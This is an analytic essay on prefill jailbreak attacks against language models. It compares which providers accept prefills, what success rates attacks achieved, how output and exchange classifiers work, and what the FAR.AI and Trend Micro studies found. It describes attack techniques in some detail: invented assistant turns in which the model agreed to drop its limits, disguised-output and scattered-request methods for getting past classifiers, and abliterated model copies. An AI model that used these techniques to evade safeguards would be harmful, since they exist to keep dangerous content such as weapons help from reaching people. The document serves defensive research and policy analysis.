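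In 2026, Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, looked at whether other services and programs accept prefills. Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash but rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, rejected them for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, although anyone can download both models and prefill them elsewhere. Common programs for running open models on one's own server, such as Ollama and vLLM, don't check message order by default, so whoever runs the server has to add that check.

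| Route to the model | Partial-turn prefill in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Rejected from Claude Opus 4.6 on, accepted on Claude 4.5 and earlier |
| OpenAI's API | Not offered |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Rejected for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Microsoft Azure | Request accepted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the model may not continue the text |
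| DeepSeek's API | Offered as an experimental feature |
| OpenRouter | Worked for 22 of the models tested |
| One's own server | Accepted by default |

The Azure row needs the qualification because a server can accept an unfinished assistant message and still start a new turn after it. The model then treats the message as a previous turn, and the attack becomes a full-turn prefill. This seems to have happened in Do's GPT-4o example, where the prefill was the start of a data object and the model wrote a new object instead of finishing the first. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a model as passing only if it continued the sentence.

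Sanders's hope that every major provider would disable prefilling has only partly come true. OpenAI and Anthropic have disabled it on their newest models. Google hadn't disabled it on the Gemini models in these tests, though it may have changed its policy for later ones, and DeepSeek deliberately offers it. An attacker who needs a particular model that blocks prefilling can no longer use this attack, but one who would accept any capable model can choose one that still allows it.

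### Trend Micro's test of hosted models

Do used Trend Micro's own scanning product to run 14 kinds of prefill attack, aiming to make models write malicious code or reveal their system prompts. Each model received 420 attempts.

| Model | Host | Prefill accepted | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
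| Qwen3-32B | Own server | Yes | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own server | Yes | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Own server | Yes | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |

Do concludes that rejecting the request is the strongest defence, because every model that accepted a prefill failed at least sometimes. The zero attack success rates for three models show that the rule works, but they are not evidence of the models' own robustness, because none of the attempts reached them. Bach and colleagues attacked one of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, without a host in between, and it gave way easily.

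The other figures are much lower than academic researchers usually report. For example, Do's attacks on Qwen3-32B rarely worked, while the attack Bach and colleagues used nearly always succeeded on a smaller model from the same family. Some of the gap could come from model size, different goals, or Do's counting each attempt separately. The figures would also be lower if the servers accepted the unfinished message and then opened a new turn. The test is therefore better evidence of which hosts accept the request than of how vulnerable each model is.

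Do's results call for caution for other reasons too. Do ran no comparison without a prefill, so some of the successes may not have needed an attack. Do's example of malicious code from Gemini is a one-line script that shows a pop-up message, a standard demonstration of a web security flaw. Do reports testing 11 models but lists ten, and reports 420 attempts when 14 attacks on 30 requests for each of two aims should come to 840. Trend Micro also sells the scanner that runs these tests, which gives it an interest in presenting the weakness as widespread.

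The most effective attacks in the test combined two kinds of prefill. They gave the model an invented earlier turn in which it had agreed to drop its restrictions, then supplied the opening of its next answer. A provider that rejects unfinished answers blocks this combination, but an attacker can keep the invented turn and end with an ordinary user message. The test didn't measure how well that version works.

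Do advises rejecting any request that ends with an assistant message and says this has no impact on normal usage. But in a post titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Claude 4.6 models kept failing partway through long tasks in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with an error about unsupported prefills. The user suspected that Antigravity had accidentally placed an assistant message last. A developer can fix such software, but until then the rule blocks legitimate work.

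Do also recommends that companies test their models with prefills even where the interface blocks them, because a changed setting or a move to another provider can allow prefills again. This partly supports training models to resist prefills, since that resistance stays with the model even when it is deployed through an interface that doesn't block them.

### What the rule leaves open

Rejecting unfinished answers still leaves full-turn prefill available. A provider could hardly forbid earlier assistant messages, because developers normally resend the whole conversation, including the model's answers, with each request. In the Claude Opus 4 tests, a long invented history of harmful answers led the model to give harmful advice about 25 percent of the time.

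The rule also binds only people who use the interface. Employees who run the model directly can write anything in its turn, and so could a thief who copied the weights. Providers sometimes loosen other protections for selected outsiders. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. The Mythos version has some safeguards lifted in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The ban on prefilling covers Mythos models as well, but the arrangement shows that a provider's public settings don't apply to everyone.

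Closing the interface also hinders safety research. Outside researchers can no longer measure how the newest Claude models respond to a partial-turn prefill, and the Claude models in Wang and colleagues' preference experiments were all from the 4.5 generation. If Anthropic reopened the feature, or if someone stole the weights, the public would have little evidence about how those models respond to prefills. Anthropic can still run such tests internally, as it did for Opus 4, but outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

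### The rule on edited histories

To close full-turn prefill as well, a provider would have to check that the assistant messages it receives are the ones its model wrote. Anthropic introduced a similar check in September 2026, for a different purpose. When a current Claude model reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, and the developer sends the block back with the next request. Under a rule Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API ties each block to the system prompt, the tool list and every earlier message, and returns an error if any of these has changed. A developer can instead have the affected blocks dropped, and the model then answers without seeing that reasoning.

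The rule targets distillation (training another model on Claude's output), not prefill attacks. Anthropic says a user could get Claude to decrypt and print a piece of encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that precedes it. It also says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts.

On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule so far applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation on new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. OpenRouter tells its customers that enforcement varies for requests made through its service.

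Even where the rule applies in full, it leaves most of the room for full-turn prefill untouched:

| What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes an earlier message and sends back the reasoning that followed it | Error |
| Makes the same change but has the reasoning dropped | Accepted |
| Sends an invented history that contains no reasoning | Accepted |
| Adds a turn by another company's model at the end | Accepted, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid |

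The last row covers the legitimate practice of switching between several companies' models in one conversation. Anthropic tells developers to add the other models' turns as ordinary text, which makes each one a full-turn prefill for Claude. The rule prevents changes to the record that precedes a piece of reasoning, but it doesn't establish who wrote each turn.

A provider could go further by signing every assistant message it sends and accepting only signed ones. That would stop developers from inventing turns, but also from switching between models or replacing old turns with a summary to save space. Even the narrower rule has disrupted ordinary software. Anthropic warned that products which summarise old turns, insert reminders or change tools mid-conversation might need adjusting, and offered new features to do some of that work. Removing partial-turn prefill disrupted customers much less,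 because they mostly had other ways to get the same results.

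## The case for checking outputs instead

A prefill attack does no harm unless the answer reaches the attacker. A provider can therefore put an output classifier between the model and the user to cut off dangerous answers. Supporters think it matters little who wrote the opening words, because the classifier checks what the answer contains. The reply to Sanders on Anthropic's behalf relied on this argument.

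It adds a factor to the earlier arithmetic:

$$P(\text{harmful answer delivered}) = P(\text{model writes it}) \times P(\text{classifier misses it})$$

In the invented example from the first section, a prefill raised the chance of a harmful answer from 2 to 97 percent. If a classifier misses one harmful answer in a hundred, only about 1 percent of the attacks get through. The prefill still improves the attacker's odds about fifty-fold, and training the model to break off harmful answers would lower them. But a provider that can accept a 1 percent success rate doesn't need that training. An attacker can keep trying, though each blocked attempt gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

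The argument assumes that a prefill doesn't change how often the classifier misses harmful output. That is probably true if the prefill is in ordinary prose. But if it starts the answer in some kind of code, the classifier has to recognise disguised harmful content and may miss more of it. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well classifiers detect harm in disguised answers.

### How an output classifier works

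*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the researchers built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One example permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for the categories on the list. The researchers then made more of these requests and answers by translating them, rewording them and putting them inside known jailbreaks.

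They used the examples to train two classifiers, both of which are themselves language models. The input classifier reads everything sent to the main model before it starts to answer. The output classifier reads only the answer and produces a score after every token. After $k$ tokens, the score estimates

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:k})$$

where $t_{1:k}$ is the answer so far and $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful. Training penalises wrong scores at every position, including the first few, so the classifier learns to predict where an answer is heading. Ambiguous openings make this difficult. If half of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.5, even if the opening itself is innocent.

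The provider's software stops the answer as soon as one score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this in training. At first every score counted separately, but by the end only the highest score so far counted, which discourages the classifier from giving a high score before it is confident.

Choosing the threshold means trading missed harm against false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, with these made-up results:

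| Threshold | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6,000 |

Even the most lenient setting blocks more harmless answers than harmful ones, because harmless requests are much more common. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false alarms.

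Blocking an answer doesn't remove the text a user has already read. During the tests, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One attacker seemed to have beaten the whole system until the researchers found the error. A model that learns to switch to a refusal partway through an answer has the same problem, but a provider with a classifier can hold text back briefly before showing it.

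### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the system, and estimate that 183 actively took part. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They were given ten questions to try and a description of how the system worked, and could earn up to $15,000 for a successful report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give.

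The attackers spent an estimated 4,700 hours on this (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. The attackers often succeeded by rewording a question until it looked innocent, or by making the model write so much that the grader gave it points.

The system that the human attackers faced refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for customers. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It blocked 95 percent of a set of jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of its training, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. But the human attackers never worked on that version, and it covered only chemical weapons. The paper's good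 evidence of robustness and of practicality therefore comes from two different systems.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of protection:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

This is the most direct evidence for spending effort on classifiers instead of more safety training, but it somewhat understates what training does. The attackers were working against a safety-trained model, so they had already dropped or changed prompts that it refused. They had also reworded many questions so heavily that even the unprotected model seldom gave an answer that counted as harmful. The comparison also used the safety training Claude had at the time, which did not include the kind of recovery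 training that Qi and colleagues propose.

Most of the improvement came from the input classifier, which checks the request and not the answer. Such a classifier has a good chance of blocking a prefill attack before the model generates anything, because the attack can leave the request in plain words, while many other jailbreaks disguise it. The results don't test this, because prefilling isn't among the techniques that Sharma and colleagues describe their attackers using.

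Researchers who ran prefill attacks on six models in April 2025 found that ordinary content filters gave little protection, and that checking how the prompt and the prefill related to each other worked better. This is plausible because an agreeable opening is a warning sign only when it follows a dangerous request.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic also moved towards checking both sides of the conversation in its next system, though for a different reason. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a request through harmless material, so the input classifier doesn't detect it. In the other, the model answers with innocent-sounding substitutes for the dangerous terms, and the output classifier doesn't flag the answer because it has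 no information about what the substitutes stand for.

Disguising the output also hurts the attacker, because it makes the model's answers less accurate. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that combined scattering with disguised output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. The difference is worrying because it suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

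The remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring as the answer grows. Its input would also include any invented earlier turns in a full-turn prefill, which may help because a history of harmful answers is itself suspicious.

The first exchange classifier took about 50 percent more computation to run than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the final version, a probe checks every exchange by applying a simple formula to numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing, which adds almost no computation. The probe's training averages the evidence over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd token doesn't set it off. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate language model, and the software then decides based on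 a weighted average of the two scores.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Customer traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

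A serious break here is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight.

The drop in computing overhead is the firmest of these results. If the older design added roughly the 24 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest one adds less than 1 percent. Overhead was once a good reason to prefer training, which adds no computation per answer, but it is now a weak one.

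The gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious breaks, so finding only one may be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments during testing. Expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage system that had no probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

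The refusal rate has improved less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but the older design as they ran it refused only 0.073 percent of requests. The new rate is still low, at 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those will be correct.

### Claude Fable 5 behind its classifiers

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but runs with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one of them goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. API developers get a refusal unless they have chosen the fallback. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that under 5 percent of sessions trigger these safeguards and that it had deliberately made them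 stricter than ideal.

In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports a test of Fable with these safeguards on. The investigator, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to be helpful without refusing, took up to 50 actions to try to draw the target into misuse. It ran about 440 investigations each on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all behind the misuse classifiers then in use. Fable appeared less open to misuse overall than the other two, and over half of its transcripts fell back to Opus 4.8.

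The classifiers probably account for most of Fable's advantage. In separate tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 was about as open to misuse as Opus 4.8, and it was more easily swayed by invented earlier turns. So a provider can make a deployed product safer without making the model itself more resistant, as supporters of output checks claim.

The test is weaker evidence about prefill in particular. Outside users can't prefill part of a turn on these models, so an investigation that imitates them has little reason to include it. The investigator could insert complete turns in the target's voice, but the overall result covers every way of eliciting misuse, not just that one. Separately comparing results with and without inserted turns, and with and without classifiers, would answer the question much better.

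The fallback also complicates the argument. When Fable's classifiers stop a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, presumably with any invented turns still in the conversation, so the attack's success depends partly on how well Opus 4.8 resists them. Blocking the request outright would avoid this, but it would be worse for a customer whose request was harmless.

On long tasks, a model may complete part of the work before a classifier blocks it. When Anthropic ran Fable on a benchmark of software exploitation, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but the flag came after 27 turns on average.

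Other testers attacked the cybersecurity safeguards directly:

- An automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocked it, completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable. With Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, it completed 57 percent.
- A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 behind nearly the same safeguards as Fable's. It produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one.
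- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got answers to single hacking questions within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably get a complete one.

The institute's result suggests that skilled attackers can make progress quickly, even where participants in a large bounty find little. The bounty is also poor evidence about prefill, because participants had no access to the API and couldn't rewind a conversation, so they probably couldn't write the model's earlier turns.

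### What a classifier doesn't cover

Classifiers cover only the subjects a provider has chosen. Anthropic sent Fable 5 and Mythos 5 plainly harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, with Fable's classifiers and fallback active. Through the API, Fable responded harmlessly 96.94 percent of the time and Mythos 97.09 percent. The difference was within the margin of error, so the extra classifiers had no measurable effect on this mix of requests. An attacker who used a prefill to get harmful content on an uncovered subject would mainly have to overcome the model's own training.

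A provider could add classifiers for more subjects, but some subjects are much harder to define than weapons. Anthropic says, for example, that it is hard to separate advice that makes drug use less dangerous from advice that enables it. The right answer often depends on who is asking and why, and a classifier strict enough to catch every bad case would also block people who need help. Each new classifier also adds more false alarms.

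On the subjects it does cover, a classifier has the advantage that a provider can replace it without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from the weeks after the launch in which Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code that exploited one. The US government responded on June 12 by placing export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

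By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government had lifted the controls. The repair was quick, but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, because a jailbreak that barely gets past them will then usually reach nothing dangerous. This seems to have happened in the Amazon case, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

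All of these protections depend on the provider running the classifier. For cybersecurity work by the partners who use Mythos 5, Anthropic instead relies on vetting the partners and on the model's training. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can do so without any classifier.

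## The objection that open-weight models can be retrained anyway

Developers who publish a model's weights give up both safeguards described in the last two sections. The only safeguard left is the model's training, which is why Struppek and colleagues want developers of open models to train against prefilling.

The objection is that anyone who downloads a model can get around its training against prefill attacks. A person who can prefill a model on their own computer can also fine-tune it on harmful examples, remove its refusals by abliteration, or download a copy that somebody else has already altered. If one of these routes is about as easy as prefilling and gives answers at least as good, blocking prefilling changes very little.

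The objection rests on a premise that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard in the weights. Defenders can therefore only hope to make harmful changes onerous. Developers also cannot withdraw or patch copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote the paper.

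### The attacker's cheapest route

The argument treats misuse as a choice between routes. Suppose an attacker wants $n$ harmful answers. Route $i$ takes a set-up time $s_i$, each attempt takes a time $a_i$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p_i$. The average total cost is

$$C_i(n) = s_i + n\,\frac{a_i}{p_i}$$

and the attacker picks the route with the lowest total. A defence against one route helps only if that route was the cheapest. Even then, it raises the attacker's cost by no more than the gap to the next cheapest.

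Here is an example with invented costs in minutes:

| Route | Set-up | Per attempt | Success rate | Cost of 1 answer | Cost of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill the original model | 10 | 2 | 50% | 14 | 410 |
| Download an altered copy | 40 | 1 | 80% | 41 | 165 |
| Fine-tune the model oneself | 600 | 1 | 90% | 601 | 711 |

Prefilling is the fastest method for an attacker who wants one answer. If the developer's training cuts prefilling's success rate to 5 percent, the time it takes rises from 14 minutes to 50, so the attacker instead downloads an altered copy of the model, which takes 41. The training therefore delays the attacker by 27 minutes, and perfect resistance would delay them no longer. With these figures, the altered copy is faster even without the training for an attacker who wants eleven or more answers, so the training makes no difference to them.

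The objection therefore depends on how much more effort the alternatives take and how good their answers are. It is strongest for persistent attackers, who do the set-up work once and then use the altered copy as often as they like, and weakest for someone who wants a single answer and has nothing installed.

The objection applies to more than prefilling. Retraining removes ordinary refusals as easily as deeper ones, so anyone who fully accepts the objection should also conclude that refusal training on open models does little against determined misuse, which may well be true. But ordinary refusals still stop people who type a harmful request and give up when the model declines. Those people don't prefill, so resistance to prefilling has no comparable benefit, except against any users who try the prompt attacks that deeper training also weakens.

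### What the FAR.AI study measured

The best evidence on both facts comes from the same study that urges developers to act. Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI published it in February 2026. They tested 50 open-weight models, mainly on ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers used 23 kinds of prefill, most of them new. An abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote the prefills for 20 of these, with five variants for each request. For the other three kinds, short programs scrambled the text of existing prefills. All of these were generic, meaning the researchers hadn't adapted them to any particular model.

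The two judging models had to agree for an attack to count in the main results, and neither was given the prefills. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone do harm, and only a 4 or 5 counted. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled each answer harmful or not.

Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five variants of prefill kind $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the two success measures are

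$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a) \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_a S(r,a)$$

The first measure describes an attacker who uses only the most effective kind of prefill, and the second describes one who tries all 115. The two can differ a lot. If one kind of prefill worked on half of the requests and another kind worked on the other half, the first measure would be 50 percent and the second 100 percent.

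For the baseline without prefills, the researchers divided the 115 answers to each request into 23 groups of five. This let them compute the same two measures, using the most successful group in place of the best kind of prefill.

| Model | Best group of 5, no prefill | Best kind of prefill | Any of 115, no prefill | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
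| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning prefilled | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

For most of these models, prefilling accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, refused more than nine in ten requests however often the researchers asked, but answered all of them when they used prefills. On a second set of 313 requests, on subjects such as disinformation, hate and ordinary crime, at least one of 115 prefills worked for between 80 and 97 percent of requests across these six models, with GPT-OSS's reasoning left empty.

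The objection is stronger for some older models, though, because they already answer many harmful requests without a prefill. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer to 93.3 percent of the ClearHarm requests at least once in 115 plain attempts. Prefilling raised that to only 98.3 percent. A patient attacker doesn't need a prefill or an altered copy of such a model, because repeating the question works almost as well.

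Larger models were generally no harder to attack with prefills. Across Meta's Llama 3 chat models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, at least one of 115 prefills succeeded on 96.6 to 98.3 percent of requests. Without a prefill, the largest model refused more reliably than the smallest. The best group of five attempts against it succeeded on 23.5 percent of requests, compared with 64.2 percent for the smallest. That advantage disappeared with the best kind of prefill, which produced harmful answers to 91.1 percent of requests in the largest model and 87.2 percent in the smallest. In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the success rate rose with size, from 69.8 percent at 4 billion parameters to 84.4 percent at 235 billion.

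Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS resisted prefill attacks better than the other models, at least while they could reason. Struppek and colleagues then wrote prefills that imitated each model's reasoning style, with little refinement. These raised the success rate on GPT-OSS to 92.2 percent. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the rate reached 54.8 percent, and 83.8 percent when they also cut the reasoning short. The resistance both models had shown was mostly to prefills that weren't designed for them.

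The measured success rate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The most effective kind of prefill succeeded against Qwen3-Next Thinking 87.7 percent of the time when one judge scored the answers and 97.2 percent when the other did. The 32.4 percent figure comes from requiring both judges to flag the same answer. They may have disagreed about answers that put harmful material in the reasoning and then ended in a refusal.

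The study's requests mostly ask for general information and need little reasoning, so its results may not carry over to difficult technical questions. The researchers reviewed some of the automatic judgements and found only a few errors, but they didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would therefore count as a successful attack.

### Prefilled originals compared with altered copies

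Struppek and colleagues directly compared prefilling with abliteration on three models. They downloaded abliterated copies that other people had published on Hugging Face, as most attackers would. They gave each copy every ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill.

They then compared the quality of the answers. For each request, they took the most helpful answer from each side, preferring longer ones, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 choose between the two for clarity, completeness and depth. They ran each comparison in both orders, in case the judge tended to pick the first answer.

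| Model | Altered copy, 5 attempts | Best kind of prefill, 5 attempts | All prefills, 115 attempts | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% | Prefilled original, 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% | Altered copy, 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% | Altered copy, 92.2% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude that prefilling and using an altered copy of the model succeed about equally often. This holds for an attacker who tries every prefill, but it compares 115 prefill attempts with five attempts on the altered copy. When each method gets five attempts, the altered copy has the higher success rate on all three models, narrowly on two and by 46 percentage points on Qwen3-Next Thinking. An attacker using prefills would also have to know which kind works best on the target model.

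The evidence on answer quality is split. For the two Qwen models, an attacker who downloaded the altered copy instead of prefilling would usually get better answers, as the objection predicts. Prefills written specially for Qwen3-Next Thinking narrowed the gap, but the judge still preferred the prefilled answer in only 28.5 percent of cases. For GPT-OSS, the altered copy would usually give the attacker worse answers. Blocking prefills on that model would therefore reduce the quality of the answers available to an attacker, at least one whose only alternative was this copy.

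The GPT-OSS result is less certain than the percentage makes it seem. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and it relies on one judge. If they chose the best of up to 115 prefilled answers and the best of five answers from the altered copy, the method favoured prefilling, which would make the Qwen results stronger and the GPT-OSS result weaker. One publisher also made both altered Qwen copies and another made the GPT-OSS one, so the difference between the Qwen and GPT-OSS results could reflect how well each publisher did the editing.

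The successful prefills on GPT-OSS also made the model less capable, because they skipped its reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems that the model normally gets 96.2 percent right, almost all of these prefills lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The prefill that imitated its reasoning lowered it by only 4.8 points. An attacker with a hard technical question would therefore need this more specialised prefill, or might do better with the altered copy. Most prefills lowered the Qwen3-Next models' scores on the same problems little or not at all.

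Kuo, Smith and Yadav compared the two routes on smaller models, and their results look far more one-sided. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), they report these attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests:

| Requests | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
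| AdvBench | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| HarmBench | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |

Much of this gap comes from how Kuo and colleagues set up the test. They used one fixed, generic prefill for every request, but for abliteration they tried 96 versions of the edit and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version worked. In the FAR.AI study, generic agreement was among the weakest kinds of prefill, with an average success rate of 19.6 percent across the large models. Agreement that named the request averaged 47.1 percent, and the most effective kind averaged 73.7 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, the best kind reached 93.3 percent, though on different requests and with five variants to try.

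Abliteration does little damage, which is the more useful finding for the objection. After Kuo and colleagues applied a single edit to the same Llama model, its score on a broad knowledge test went from 68.0 to 67.0 percent. At least for this model, altered copies are still good enough to be worth using, contrary to what some people hope.

### Whether prefilling is easier than using an altered copy

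Supporters of training against prefills reply that prefilling is the easiest of these routes. It takes a few lines of code and needs no training run or special download. It also works on the day of a model's release, before anyone has had time to alter it.

The FAR.AI study supports this only in part, because most of its prefills came from an abliterated model. An attacker who followed the same method would already have an altered copy of Gemma and could ask it the harmful question directly. Prefilling a second model makes sense only if that model is more capable. An attacker can write prefills by hand instead, but the simplest ones usually fail.

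Altered copies have become very easy to get. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search of Hugging Face for models whose publishers had deliberately removed the safety training. The company found 3,471 of them from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions, mostly made by other people to run on ordinary computers.

Making an altered copy used to require some knowledge of how these models work internally. In November 2025, a new tool reduced the job to a single command. Publishers released about 89 new altered models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. Taking down an altered model achieves little, because copies exist under other accounts and in other formats. One account with 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but downstream copies of its models remained.

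None of this research timed people trying the different routes, though the argument depends on how long each one takes. The evidence suggests that prefilling saves an attacker a search and a download if they already have the original model running. It probably saves nothing if they are starting from scratch, since the altered copy takes about as long to download as the original. The saving is likely to be greatest for new and very large models. About 41 percent of the repositories that 10a Labs found hold models of only 3 to 8 billion parameters, though the copies in the FAR.AI comparison show that people alter much larger ones too.

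### Hosts that serve the original weights

Many people use open models through a hosting company because the largest ones, such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, need more hardware than most people own. These customers normally can't edit the model's weights. If the host accepts prefills, as some on OpenRouter do, prefilling may be their only way to attack the model, and the objection fails for them.

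This is the best-supported of the replies, because such hosts certainly exist. Common server programs accept prefills by default, as Do noted, so a company that hosts an open model may allow prefilling without having decided to. The host could fix this by rejecting prefills or adding a classifier, which would take less work than it would take the developer to retrain the model. But the developer and the host are usually different companies, and the developer can't make every host do this, so the model's own training is the only safeguard that is present at all of them.

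An attacker can also look for a host that serves altered models. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model and sells access to uncensored models for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. Its customers don't need to use a prefill or download a model. Training against prefilling therefore protects most when a model is too large to run at home and no host offers an altered version. This is true of some of the most capable open models, whose misuse would also matter most.

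### Whether small barriers stop casual misuse

A third group accepts that determined attackers will always find a way, and is more concerned with stopping less determined people. Many people give up at a minor inconvenience, so a defence that adds only half an hour, like the 27 extra minutes in the invented example, could still prevent a good deal of harm.

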